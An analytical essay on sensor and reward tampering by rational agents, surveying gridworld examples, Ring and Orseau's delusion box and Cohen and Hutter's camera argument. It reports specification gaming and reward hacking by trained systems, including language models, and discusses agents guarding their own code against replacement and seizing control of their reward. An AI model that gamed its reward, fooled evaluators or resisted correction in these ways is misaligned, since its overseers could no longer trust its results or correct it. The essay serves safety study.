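# Would a sufficiently intelligent rational agent necessarily tamper with the sensor that measures its success?

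## The question and the premises it depends on

Designers can rarely score an artificial agent directly on what they want from it, so they measure something that usually correlates with it. The agent's success is then measured by a sensor, which may be a camera, a test suite or a human judge. An agent that acts in the same world as the sensor could, in principle, improve the reading by interfering with the sensor. This is called sensor tampering, and some AI safety researchers have long argued that any sufficiently intelligent and rational agent would eventually do it.

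*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example that contains most of what the argument needs. A robot moves around a grid and pushes diamonds and rocks by walking into them. Its designers want diamonds in a marked goal area. The robot's camera covers only the four squares above and to its right, and a program gives reward according to the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The grid holds one real diamond, which the robot can push to the goal area in a few steps. Each time the robot visits a certain other square, the camera is corrupted so that a fake diamond appears in one of the four squares in view. The fakes move with the robot, as if taped to the lens, and an attempt to add a fifth clears them all. The robot gets the most reward by adding four fakes and then walking to the goal area,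 and it doesn't need to move the real diamond to do so.

The *target state* is the condition of the world that the designers want, which here is diamonds in the goal area. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that stands in for it, the number of diamonds in the picture. The *sensor* is whatever turns the world into that picture, including the lens. The *observed reward* is the number the robot receives, which can differ from the intended reward, a count of real diamonds. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given everything it has done and seen so far. Two examples are "push the diamond in and stop" and "tape up four pictures, then go to the goal area."

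In simplified notation, let *s* be the state of the grid, *c* the condition of the camera and *p* the reward program. The camera produces an image *o* = *O*(*s*, *c*), and the program turns the image into a reward *r* = *R*(*o*, *p*). The designers want the robot to raise *r* by changing *s*, but changes to *c* and *p* also affect *r*.

### Gaming and tampering

An agent can earn an undeserved score without tampering with the camera or the program. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game. It learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and collected a high observed reward while losing every race. The score counter worked correctly, but it counted targets hit instead of races won. Similarly, if the program rewarded each *arrival* of a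 diamond in the goal area, the diamond robot could raise its score by moving one diamond back and forth across the line.

This is *specification gaming*, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term covers any way of doing this. *Reward tampering* is the narrower case in which the agent changes the process that produces the reward. On the grid, it can do so through *c*, with the taped pictures, which is sensor tampering. It can also tamper through *p*, as in a companion example from Everitt and colleagues. There the program starts out wrongly rewarding rocks, and the robot can walk onto squares that switch how much a rock or a diamond earns. A robot that maximises observed reward sets both to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. *Scalable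 agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists further points of attack: the human feedback that trains a learned reward program, and the machine register that holds the final number.

The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. Designers can in principle fix the boat race by writing a better score, but no better counting rule would stop an agent from putting pictures over a lens. As a commenter wrote under DeepMind's *Specification gaming* on the forum LessWrong, even if a reward function captured the task perfectly, designers would still have to make sure that the agent did not tamper with the function's implementation. To address tampering, Leike and colleagues focus instead on the integrity of the software and hardware that carry the reward.

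Writers do not agree on the labels, so evidence filed under one name may concern something else. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as one of the problems within specification gaming. Leike and colleagues use *reward hacking* for both gaming and tampering, so a count of "reward hacking" incidents may include many cases of gaming and very few of sensor tampering. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from tampering in their introduction but later describe tampering with inputs as "a specific variety of gaming". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses "measurement tampering" for interference with sensors and "reward tampering" only for changes to the reward function or its calculation. *Wireheading*, an older word for an agent's direct control of its own reward signal, is also still used, and *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*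 (2025) applies it to any manipulation of the measurement process.

Some cases are also hard to classify under any set of labels. Suppose the robot leaves the lens clean and props a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, as it did before. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the test must be whether the image still tracks the features relevant to the task, in this case the diamonds. The photograph prevents this, so they count the trick as tampering. But what the image shows also changes when the robot turns its head, which is acceptable. They therefore add that a change is tampering only if it goes beyond the "intended range of variation", which depends on what the designers had in mind.

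Something close to the photograph example has happened in training. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made human evaluators think it was holding the object. They discuss this as a case of inaccurate human feedback, but "sensor tampering" would fit about as well. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) concede in *REALab* that tampering "can be tricky to define precisely, despite clear intuitions in specific cases". This vagueness makes incidents harder to count, but it matters less for the question about the robot, because taping pictures to a lens is tampering under any definition.

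### What "rational", "intelligent" and "necessarily" mean

In this argument, an agent is *rational* if it chooses the action with the highest expected value, given its own goal and beliefs. The definition does not specify what the goal is.

*Sufficiently intelligent* describes what the agent can work out and carry out, and again leaves its goal unspecified. Everitt and colleagues describe more capable agents as, among other things, better at making plans and counterfactual predictions in novel and complex environments. An intelligent diamond robot can predict how a picture on the lens would affect the count, and can put the picture there.

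The word *necessarily* makes this a claim about every sufficiently intelligent rational agent rather than a prediction about some of them, so one coherent counterexample refutes it. People who discuss tampering often mean something weaker, and they use the same wording for at least three claims of different strength.

The mildest claim is that tampering is *optimal for a given goal*, meaning that the best policy for an agent with that goal in a given environment includes tampering. This kind of claim can be settled by proof. For example, anyone can check on the grid that taping the lens is optimal for a robot that wants a high count in the picture. For the general case, Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard reinforcement learning agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs. (An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps to achieve what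 it values.) They say "may" because their method, which traces causal paths from the agent's actions to its reward, can rule out an incentive when a path is missing but can't prove there is an incentive just because a path exists. For instance, if the reward program already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by rewriting it.

A stronger claim is that tampering is *likely in trained systems*. This has to be tested empirically, because knowing the optimal policy does not settle what a trained system will do. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports that agents trained with *proximal policy optimisation*, a widely used algorithm, wireheaded in both of the tasks tried. They ended their episodes with their "needs" relieved and the task unsolved, although solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting checked. So a trained system can tamper even when doing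 so is a mistake by its own reward. Trained systems can also fail to tamper when tampering would increase their reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models from 2025 on text versions of classic safety gridworlds, including a tomato-watering task where a model can raise its observed reward through a corrupted view of the plants. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 but a hidden score for real performance of only 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The best possible hidden score is around 15, so Qwen may simply have been bad at the game, including at cheating, but the results show how far systems can differ in the same environment. Even when tampering occurs, it can be rare. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts the rate at under one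 per cent in the held-out test environments of an experiment that had trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks.

The strongest claim is that any capable agent would inevitably tamper with the sensor that measures its success. No experiment could establish this, because the claim covers agents nobody has built. It requires an argument from the nature of intelligence and rationality alone.

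*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes two claims about tampering that differ in strength and are easy to confuse. The first, one of the firmest recent statements of the worry, is that tampering is "a uniquely rational solution for an agent that takes reward maximization seriously". This is a claim about what is optimal for one kind of goal. The second is that an actual agent would "plausibly" tamper if it were intelligent enough to plan the tampering and had the means to carry it out.

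### Five premises

To get from "intelligent and rational" to "will tamper", the argument needs five things to be true of the agent and its situation.

1. The agent values the reading.
2. Tampering is physically possible.
3. The agent discovers that it is possible.
4. Tampering pays, once the agent has counted its costs and risks.
5. Nothing in the agent's decision rule stops it from taking the option.

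If all five premises hold, a robot that maximises expected value will tape up its lens. The conclusion no longer follows if any premise fails, though the robot might still tamper by accident or for an unrelated reason.

Suppose that pushing diamonds gives a count of one and taping the lens gives a count of four. A robot with a *reading-based goal*, one whose satisfaction depends only on what the robot observes or receives, values taping at four and pushing at one. A robot with a *world-based goal*, which depends on where it believes the diamonds really are, values taping at zero and pushing at one. Both robots choose the policy they value most, and they can share every belief about cameras, so rationality alone does not determine which goal a robot has. Everitt and colleagues (2017) define such a pair of agents. Each weighs the possible environments by the same beliefs and picks the policy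 with the highest expected total, but one adds up true reward and the other adds up observed reward.

Tampering is easy to represent on a grid with a special square for it, but the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning (training by reward) rules it out by assuming that the reward arrives through a channel the agent's actions cannot affect. Kumar and colleagues object that a real agent and the source of its feedback are part of the same causally connected world, and they built a simulator that reflects this. The current reward in the simulator is the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push. Moving one block corrupts the reading until the next update, while moving the other corrupts it permanently.

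An agent may be able to tamper with its sensor but not notice that it can. It could discover this by reasoning that its score depends on a lens and that tape can cover the lens. It could also discover tampering by luck during training, without understanding it. Everitt and colleagues leave open which of the two serious tampering would require.

An agent's incentive to tamper depends on more than the size of the fake score. The diamond robot steers by the same camera that its reward program uses, so each picture it puts on the lens also blocks some of its own view. Everitt and colleagues note that this weakens the incentive, and that the effect disappears if the agent and the program have separate cameras. Separate cameras would also remove the main drawback of a *delusion box*, a device that gives an agent complete control of the program's inputs. The incentive also depends on whether the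 designers might check on the robot and switch it off.

The premise about the decision rule is the one people most often leave unstated. Rationality alone doesn't establish it, though it can seem to. A maximiser takes the best option by definition, but the definition leaves open how it evaluates its options. One maximising robot might score an imagined future by the number its reward program would output at that later time. Another might score the same future with the program it is running now, so it would give a plan to rewrite the program no credit for the inflated numbers that would follow. An agent might also have a rule that excludes certain actions before it maximises.

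Greater capability plausibly strengthens the middle three premises. An agent with better hacking skills can reach more of the machinery that scores it. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption of the reward process to hold indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. Exploits also become easier to discover. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. A skilled agent can also tamper with less effort and hide it better, which raises the expected benefit of tampering. This last effect is the least certain, because the same skill makes honest work easier too. Leike and colleagues say that higher performance could bring more surprising unintended behaviour, or better-aligned behaviour from an agent that is more competent at avoiding unsafe states.

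Capability alone seems much less likely to make the other two premises true. If an agent evaluates plans in a way that gives tampering no credit, better planning helps it find plans that score higher on that same evaluation. Everitt and colleagues rely on this when they describe their designs as robust to arbitrary increases in capability, as far as tampering goes.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that intelligence affects what an agent values. A simple agent may only associate reward with doing what people ask. A smarter one that understands how its training works may see that a memory location received a high number in every past success, and conclude that only the number ever counted. The paper compares this agent to a grown bear that has noticed it can take the fish from its trainer's hand, but the bear wanted fish from the start. Learning where its reward comes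 from gives the agent a true belief about computers, and that belief gives it a reason to seize the memory location only if it already wanted reward.

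## Why an agent that values its sensor reading would tamper

The case for tampering is strongest for an agent that already wants a high reading, and much of the theory concerns one such agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) starts from decision theory, which defines rational action for an agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment, whereas AIXI has to learn them. Yudkowsky (2015) describes AIXI in plain language. It considers every computable explanation of how its actions and observations relate to its rewards, gives simpler explanations more weight, and looks for the strategy with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power. That also makes it a useful test case, because poor planning can't be the reason if it does something its designers dislike.

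Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recounts that Hutter's 2005 book discussed whether AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans, might manipulate or threaten those humans to get more. In January 2005, Yudkowsky posted *Technical definitions of FAI* (friendly AI) to a mailing list. He was looking for a property that one could prove a self-improving AI would keep, and he gave "maximize reward channel" as an example of a bad one. The AI might redefine the channel as an internal counter that it can easily increase, which would leave the proof valid but useless. Yudkowsky added that even if everything worked as Hutter specified, AIXI would rearrange everything in its power to keep the channel at its maximum, without regard for human lives. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same argument about a button that AIXI's programmers press when they like what it does. Taking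 control of the button is a better way to get reward than working out what the programmers want.

These arguments are only a few sentences long and leave most of their assumptions unstated. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) states them and compares four agents that value different things.

### The idealised agent

Ring and Orseau define an agent by the actions and observations open to it, a utility function, a horizon function and a prior. The utility function *u* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every *history*, which is the full sequence of what the agent has observed and done. The horizon function *w* determines how much weight each future step gets. An environment is a program that takes the agent's actions and returns observations, and the prior ρ assigns a probability to every possible environment before any evidence comes in. As the history grows,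 the agent discards every environment that would have produced different observations.

To choose an action, the agent works through everything that could follow from it:

*V*(*h*, *a*) = Σ ρ(*o* | *h*, *a*) · *V*(*h*, *a*, *o*), summed over all observations *o*

*V*(*h*) = *w* · *u*(*h*) + the highest *V*(*h*, *a*) over all actions *a*

In the first line, the value of action *a* after history *h* is the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. In the second line, the value of a history is its own weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. The agent takes the action with the highest value. This is the definition of rationality from the five-premise argument, with perfect planning.

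Each observation the reward maximiser receives consists of a reward between 0 and 1 and some other information about the world. The agent takes the latest reward as its utility and gives equal weight to every step up to a fixed distance into the future. With AIXI's prior, which favours environments with short programs, this agent is AIXI.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau then split the environment into an *inner environment*, which is the world the designers care about, and a *delusion box*. The box applies a function to the inner environment's observations before they reach the agent, and the agent can program that function. Every action therefore has two parts, a program for the box and an action in the inner environment. At first the box passes every observation on unchanged.

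For the diamond robot, the inner environment is the grid with its one real diamond, and the box works like a lens that the robot can cover with any picture. The box is more convenient than tape because the agent can reprogram it and take another action in the same step. Nothing in the inner environment can read the program to find out what the agent has done to its inputs.

A reward maximiser can program the box to replace the reward with a constant 1, the highest possible value, and leave the rest of each observation alone. Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that the box exists.

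### How sure the agent has to be

Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to there being a box. Let *r* be the average reward per step it expects to earn without using the box in a world that has one.

Using the box is worth more than *P*, because the agent gets 1 at every step if the box exists and at worst nothing if it doesn't.

Not using the box is worth less than *P* · *r* + (1 − *P*) · 1, which simplifies to 1 − *P*(1 − *r*). This bound favors honest work because it assumes the agent earns the maximum reward in every world without a box.

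The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when *P* > 1 − *P*(1 − *r*), which rearranges to

*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

Writing the same condition as *P*(1 − *r*) > 1 − *P* makes it easier to see why the threshold rises with *r*. The left side is what the agent expects to gain from the box, given that it gets an extra 1 − *r* if the box is real. The right side is the most it can expect to lose, given that it loses at most a full reward of 1 if the box is not real. An agent that gets 0.9 honestly can gain only 0.1 and might lose 1, so it needs odds of ten to one that the box is real before it tries. An agent that gets 0.1 honestly can gain 0.9, so it needs odds only slightly better than even.

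| Expected reward without the box, *r* | Credence at which box use is guaranteed, 1/(2 − *r*) | Switching point if honest work pays *r* in every world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The last column shows how conservative the bound is. Suppose that honest work yields a reward of *r* whether or not there is a box, and that a failed attempt to use a box yields no reward. The agent then risks only *r* instead of 1, so it switches as soon as *P* exceeds *r*. If *r* is low, the agent would switch long before the guarantee applies. If a failed attempt lost the agent no reward, any credence above zero would be enough. So an agent whose credence is below Ring and Orseau's threshold may still use the box.

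A high reward from honest work delays tampering in this model but does not prevent it. The threshold stays below 1 for every *r* below 1, so if the box is real and evidence for it keeps accumulating, the agent's credence eventually passes the threshold. Only an agent that expects the maximum reward from honest work has nothing to gain from tampering. A more skilled agent may get more reward from honest work, which would raise the threshold, but it may also become sure of the box sooner.

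Ring and Orseau add that the problem would also affect a *Gödel machine*, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite increases its utility. The proof requirement would not stop it from using the box, because a constant reward of 1 is an improvement by its own utility function. In Yudkowsky's example of the redefined reward channel, the guarantee also protects the wrong quantity.

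### Agents that value something other than reward

The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 when it achieves its goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the value. Ring and Orseau define the goal as a function of the agent's observations, so the agent cannot have the goal of putting a diamond in the goal area. The closest it can have is a goal such as "the image shows a diamond in the goal area".

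This agent uses the box when faking the right observations is sufficiently faster than producing them honestly. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal takes *k* steps to display, and honest work takes *n* steps. Using the box is worth more than *P* · 2⁻ᵏ and honest work is worth at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the agent uses the box if *P* exceeds 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ, and may use it at lower values. If one image is enough and pushing the diamond takes four steps, this threshold is 1/8. If pushing takes ten steps, it is 1/512. Longer jobs therefore make tampering attractive at much lower credences. The agent has no reason to tamper if honest work takes no longer than the fake.

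The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It could do this by learning how the world works, which is presumably what a designer would hope for. With the box, it can instead feed itself an endless sequence of zeros and predict zeros.

Ring and Orseau's argument that the agent will tamper relies on a result about learning. A good predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ(*q*) errors before it has learned environment *q*, because each error rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities by weight. Learning that the environment contains *some* box is easier than identifying the environment. For example, if the true environment has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and all environments with boxes together have a prior of 2⁻¹⁰, the agent needs about 100 errors to identify the environment but only about 10 to conclude that there is a box. It then has no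 reason to keep learning about the world, since every surprise lowers its utility.

Both of these agents blind themselves. The reward maximiser can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of its view intact, but these two generally have to replace the view itself. Ring and Orseau compare using the box to human drug use, and think the comparison fits these two better because the reward maximiser can still reason and receive information.

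The *knowledge-seeking agent* behaves differently. Its utility is −ρ(*h*), the negative of the prior probability of its history, so it does best when its history rules out as many environments as possible. It looks for observations that it could not have predicted, and a sequence it has programmed doesn't provide them. Its history includes the program it sent to the box, and every environment with a working box would return the same output for that program, so the agent cannot use the output to tell those environments apart. To do that, it has to leave the inner environment's observations alone.

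Ring and Orseau argue only that the *optimal* knowledge-seeker, which already has full knowledge of the true environment when it plans, will not use the box consistently, so it may still use it occasionally. They expect a knowledge-seeker that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly, but they don't prove it. They also suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument about self-deception gives this some support, but it doesn't show that the agent would be useful. A knowledge-seeker on the diamond grid would push the diamond into the goal area only if it could learn something by doing so.

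### Agents that can lose their code

None of these agents loses anything by using the box. A reward maximiser with its reward fixed at 1 has no reason to prefer one action in the inner environment over another, and under Ring and Orseau's tie-breaking convention it would pick among them in alphabetical order. *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay on the LessWrong wiki, lists "immortalism" among the signs that AIXI is a Cartesian design, one that treats the agent as outside the world it reasons about.

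Ring and Orseau therefore put the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and change it. An infinitely fast computer outside that environment runs whatever code is there. An agent can now die, meaning that other code replaces its own. For comparison, they define a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

They then consider a simple case in which only two programs can ever occupy the agent's place: the reward maximiser and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The optimal reward maximiser programs the box to output 1, so the reward is 1 while its code is intact and 0 if the simpleton replaces it. This matches the survival agent's utility function, which is 1 exactly when the original code is intact. Since the two agents have the same utilities and horizon, they behave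 the same way.

The risk of having its code rewritten gives the reward maximiser a reason to act in the world after it has tampered. It no longer needs the diamond, but it must know what could rewrite its code and how to avoid it. The box helps by passing on information about the true state of the inner environment alongside the fake reward. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, since they must observe the world to stay safe but stop observing it to satisfy themselves. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first find a safe place to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It might also pursue its goal in the inner environment without tampering if that looked safer. The knowledge-seeker needs to survive too, but survival doesn't benefit it unless it keeps learning.

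The result supports only part of Yudkowsky's prediction. In Ring and Orseau's special case, the agent has an incentive to protect its code. Whether it would hide in a corner or seize everything within reach depends on what threatens it and how it can respond, and the model specifies neither. The model also leaves out a threat that a physical agent would face. If someone could disconnect the box without touching the code, the reward maximiser would have to guard the box too, and it would no longer behave exactly like the survival agent.

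### What the argument takes for granted

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Readers can check the threshold for the reward maximiser in a few lines, as above. Ring and Orseau prove the mortality result for two programs, then suggest that it has "a more general meaning". To extend their results from optimal agents to agents that have to learn, they rely mostly on the expectation that the learners will converge to optimal behaviour.

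Ring and Orseau make a more important assumption in a footnote. The agent doesn't know in advance that part of its action programs a box, but they assume it has already explored enough for its credence in the box to be "as high as needed". The argument therefore assumes from the start that tampering is possible and that the agent has discovered this.

Their own work on the survival agent shows why this is a substantial assumption. They describe an environment where a certain action deletes the agent's code for one step. After enough of these deletions, the survival agent never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the environment later changes. A cautious agent could miss a delusion box in the same way. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) asks whether AIXI, as the brain of a humanoid robot, would manipulate or threaten its teacher for more reward. It leaves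 the question unanswered, but says that the answers to many such questions probably depend on AIXI's upbringing. According to the paper, for example, AIXI would commit suicide if its upbringing had taught it that maximum reward follows forever, but not if it expected minimum reward. By the same logic, an AIXI that expected terrible rewards from tampering with its own inputs would leave them alone and never learn that it was wrong.

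An agent could also find the box by reasoning rather than exploring. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* supposes that humans watch an AI closely during training, so it never gets a chance to tamper with its reward mechanism. The paper argues that the AI may still reason about the possibility later and come to see its past rewards as the output of that mechanism. This seems right for an agent that reasons well and understands computers well, and it would make close supervision during training a weak defence. However, this is a claim about what such an agent could infer, and Ring and Orseau's model does not establish it.

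An agent could also reason its way to the opposite belief. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a variant of AIXI that still seeks reward. Under the conditions of the paper's proof, the agent eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world affects its reward, so it has no incentive to intervene there. An earlier version of the paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, cites Ring and Orseau for ordinary AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". That wording is stronger than Ring and Orseau's argument, which applies to an AIXI that has a delusion box and has come to believe in it.

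Using the box also takes no time or effort, and even in the mortal version it doesn't make anyone more likely to rewrite the agent's code, so the premise that tampering benefits the agent holds. If tampering took time or effort, or risked someone noticing and intervening, the comparison would be between 1 minus the resulting loss and *r*, and an agent with a high *r* might well keep working.

The last premise, that nothing in the agent's decision rule stops it from tampering, is true by design because these agents are plain maximisers with no forbidden actions. The reward maximiser values reward from the box as much as any other reward.

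Four of the five premises are built into the setup and hold for all four agents, including the knowledge-seeker. The agents use the same kind of prior, plan perfectly and have access to the same box. They differ only in their utility and horizon functions. Three of them use the box constantly but the knowledge-seeker does not, so the difference in outcome comes from what the agents value.

The comparison also shows that the premise "the agent values the reading" is slightly too broad. The knowledge-seeker's utility also depends only on its history, but it values observations for what they reveal about the environment, and it can't manufacture that with a program of its own. The reward maximiser, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker each value a pattern of observations equally whether it comes from the world or from the box. The result therefore depends on the agent valuing a reading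 it can produce for itself. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard responds by proposing to compute utility from the agent's model of the environment instead.

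## Whether reward data can teach an agent to value the state and not the reading

Under Hibbard's proposal, someone has to write the utility function. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, see two obstacles to this. Some goals, such as making humans happy, are vague. The function also has to work with the agent's internal representation of the world, which its designers may not understand if the agent is a neural network. Reward avoids both problems, because designers only have to react to what the agent does. Ideally, an agent that starts out not knowing what its designers want could learn, from enough well-chosen rewards, that they want diamonds in the goal area.

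Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that rewards alone can't teach an agent to value the state and not the reading. Their idealised agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", meaning the reward from whatever pleased the designers enough to send it.

### The box and the camera

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. It assumes a magic box that displays a perfect measure of how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

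The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. The *box hypothesis* is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the *camera hypothesis* is that it equals the number the camera sees. (Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models.) If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both hypotheses have predicted every reward equally well.

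The agent can hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera to test whether its reward depends on the number the box displays or the number the camera sees. It then receives a reward of 1 whatever the box displays, which refutes the hypothesis that the box's number determines the reward. From then on, an agent that wants reward will try to control what the camera sees.

The test can't have the opposite result, because every reward the agent observes has passed through the camera. Strictly speaking, the same reasoning also threatens the camera hypothesis. Cohen mentions another hypothesis, that the reward equals the number sent down a wire after the program has read the picture. An agent that tampered with the wire would find that hypothesis right and the camera hypothesis wrong. So the one hypothesis that no observation can refute is that the reward is whatever the agent receives,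 which is close to a tautology.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the agent starts out 99% confident in the box hypothesis and gives the camera hypothesis the other 1%. Bayes' rule updates the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × *P*(observation | box) / *P*(observation | camera)

While the sensor is intact, each reward is equally likely whether reward depends on the state or on the reading. If the odds between these two hypotheses start at 99 to 1, they therefore stay at 99 to 1 however many rewards the agent receives.

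Now the agent holds up the paper while the box displays 0.3. The camera hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 with near certainty. Suppose the box hypothesis gives that reward a one-in-a-million chance, to allow for glitches. A single reward of 1 then moves the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of the box to about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the camera.

Whether the agent would run the test depends on how much it expects to gain. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step, the paper yields 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is true, and the agent loses one step's reward if the test fails. With *N* steps left, the test has a 1% chance of gaining 0.4*N* and a 99% chance of losing 0.6. It is worth running if 0.004*N* > 0.594, which is true when at least 149 steps remain.

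| Initial credence in the camera hypothesis | Steps left at which the test starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 149 |
| 1 in a million | about 1.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 1.5 billion |

The agent might also get the evidence by accident. If a reflection or a misread digit ever makes the camera's number differ from the box's, the reward will match the camera's number.

Ordinary training data does not affect the two figures that matter most here. The 1% is the agent's prior, and the one in a million depends on how the agent thinks a reward can go wrong.

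### The six assumptions

The full argument rests on six numbered assumptions about advanced agents. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter claim that any sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning system that satisfies them is "likely to go wrong", which is weaker than saying that every capable agent must tamper. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. The agent generates hypotheses about its unknown environment, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a human would.
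2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the intended hypothesis.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. If its range of actions is rich enough, taking control of its reward for good is probably possible.
6. It can beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

Cohen supports the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must use its first few runs of each game to guess what earns reward and test those guesses. The assumption seems right for any agent that has to learn what people want from it as it works, but it is less convincing for narrow tasks. Cohen grants that a system could probably do some of those well without such reasoning. The argument also depends on the agent wanting reward,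 which Alex Turner disputes.

An agent that maximises expected value automatically satisfies the planning assumption, since the expected value of a test includes whatever the agent could do with the result. Agents with other decision rules may not. Cohen designed one such agent, a pessimistic one that considers many models consistent with its past and judges each plan by the worst outcome any of them predicts. Covering the camera is new to the agent, so if it is pessimistic enough, at least one model will predict a low reward for doing so. Cohen doesn't expect normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce such an agent unless someone sets out to build it.

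The assumption about bias is the most contestable of the six, and rationality doesn't imply it. Bayes' rule governs how an agent updates its prior but puts almost no limits on the prior itself. An agent that starts at a billion to one in favour of the box is as rational as one that starts at 99 to 1.

Cohen agrees that this assumption holds for some agents and fails for others. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis that includes a planet, a computer on it and a simulated game inside the computer, so the program would take the intended hypothesis for granted. But Cohen expects the difference in complexity to shrink for an agent whose job already requires a detailed model of cameras and computers. If a hypothesis's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, a gap of 30 bits favors the simpler hypothesis by about a billion to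 one. An agent that already has the camera in its model may need only a few extra bits to refer to it.

He also argues that an agent will be less capable if it becomes convinced of one hypothesis when its past experience can't distinguish that hypothesis from others. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to keep an open mind about how the world works, but a weaker reason to expect them to do so about what their designers want. An agent with a strong bias about what its designers want could still accurately predict what the camera will show, and the bias wouldn't hurt its performance on any job where the box and the camera agree.

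Designers might try to create the bias with data. A host of the podcast Hear This Idea suggested blocking the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message also has to reach the agent through some physical signal, such as a button press. The agent could then still believe that the reward is what the camera sees, except when someone presses the button. The examples don't refute the camera hypothesis, but they make it more complicated and therefore less probable to an agent that prefers simple explanations. Cohen said he would like people to study whether methods like this could produce a large enough bias.

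How much reward an agent gives up to run a test depends on what it can do and how far ahead it plans. A program that can only move chess pieces may have no way to run one. An agent that cares only about a short episode gives up a larger share of its total reward to each experiment, and Cohen accepts that the assumption can fail in that case. He seems right that a brilliant, far-sighted agent acting in the physical world could usually find a test that sacrifices little reward, like the one in his example, which needs only a piece of paper.

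The piece of paper wouldn't keep the reward at 1 for long, though, because people would notice and shut the agent down. Cohen therefore considers small-scale tampering a poor plan for an agent that wants reward over the long term. His argument needs the last two assumptions, which would let the agent take control of everything that might interfere with the camera. Cohen and Hutter expect such an agent to compete with humans for all the usable energy on Earth to keep the camera safe. Cohen thinks that sealing the agent and its operator in a secure room together could make the assumption about actions false. The assumption about weaker opponents is nearly true by definition if "sufficiently advanced" has no upper limit, but it doesn't specify how advanced the agent must be. Cohen doesn't think that using other AI systems as guards would help, because a more advanced agent could offer to secure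 maximum reward for them too.

### Treating reward as evidence

In the illustration, the agent treats the 1 on the paper as a real reward. A person would probably say that the paper explains the 1 and that they have learned nothing about the box. To reason this way, the agent needs a different version of the box hypothesis, in which the number on the box is what counts and the reward indicates that number *unless something blocks the camera*. This version predicts a reward of 1 during the test as confidently as the camera hypothesis does. If it starts with the same 99% probability, the odds in its favor are still 99 to 1 after the test.

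The test now can neither refute nor confirm the intended goal. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives a formal example of this. When an agent can't always perceive its reward, it may be unable to learn anything about which of two hypotheses is correct, even if all its actions are reversible. It then keeps whichever goal its prior favoured.

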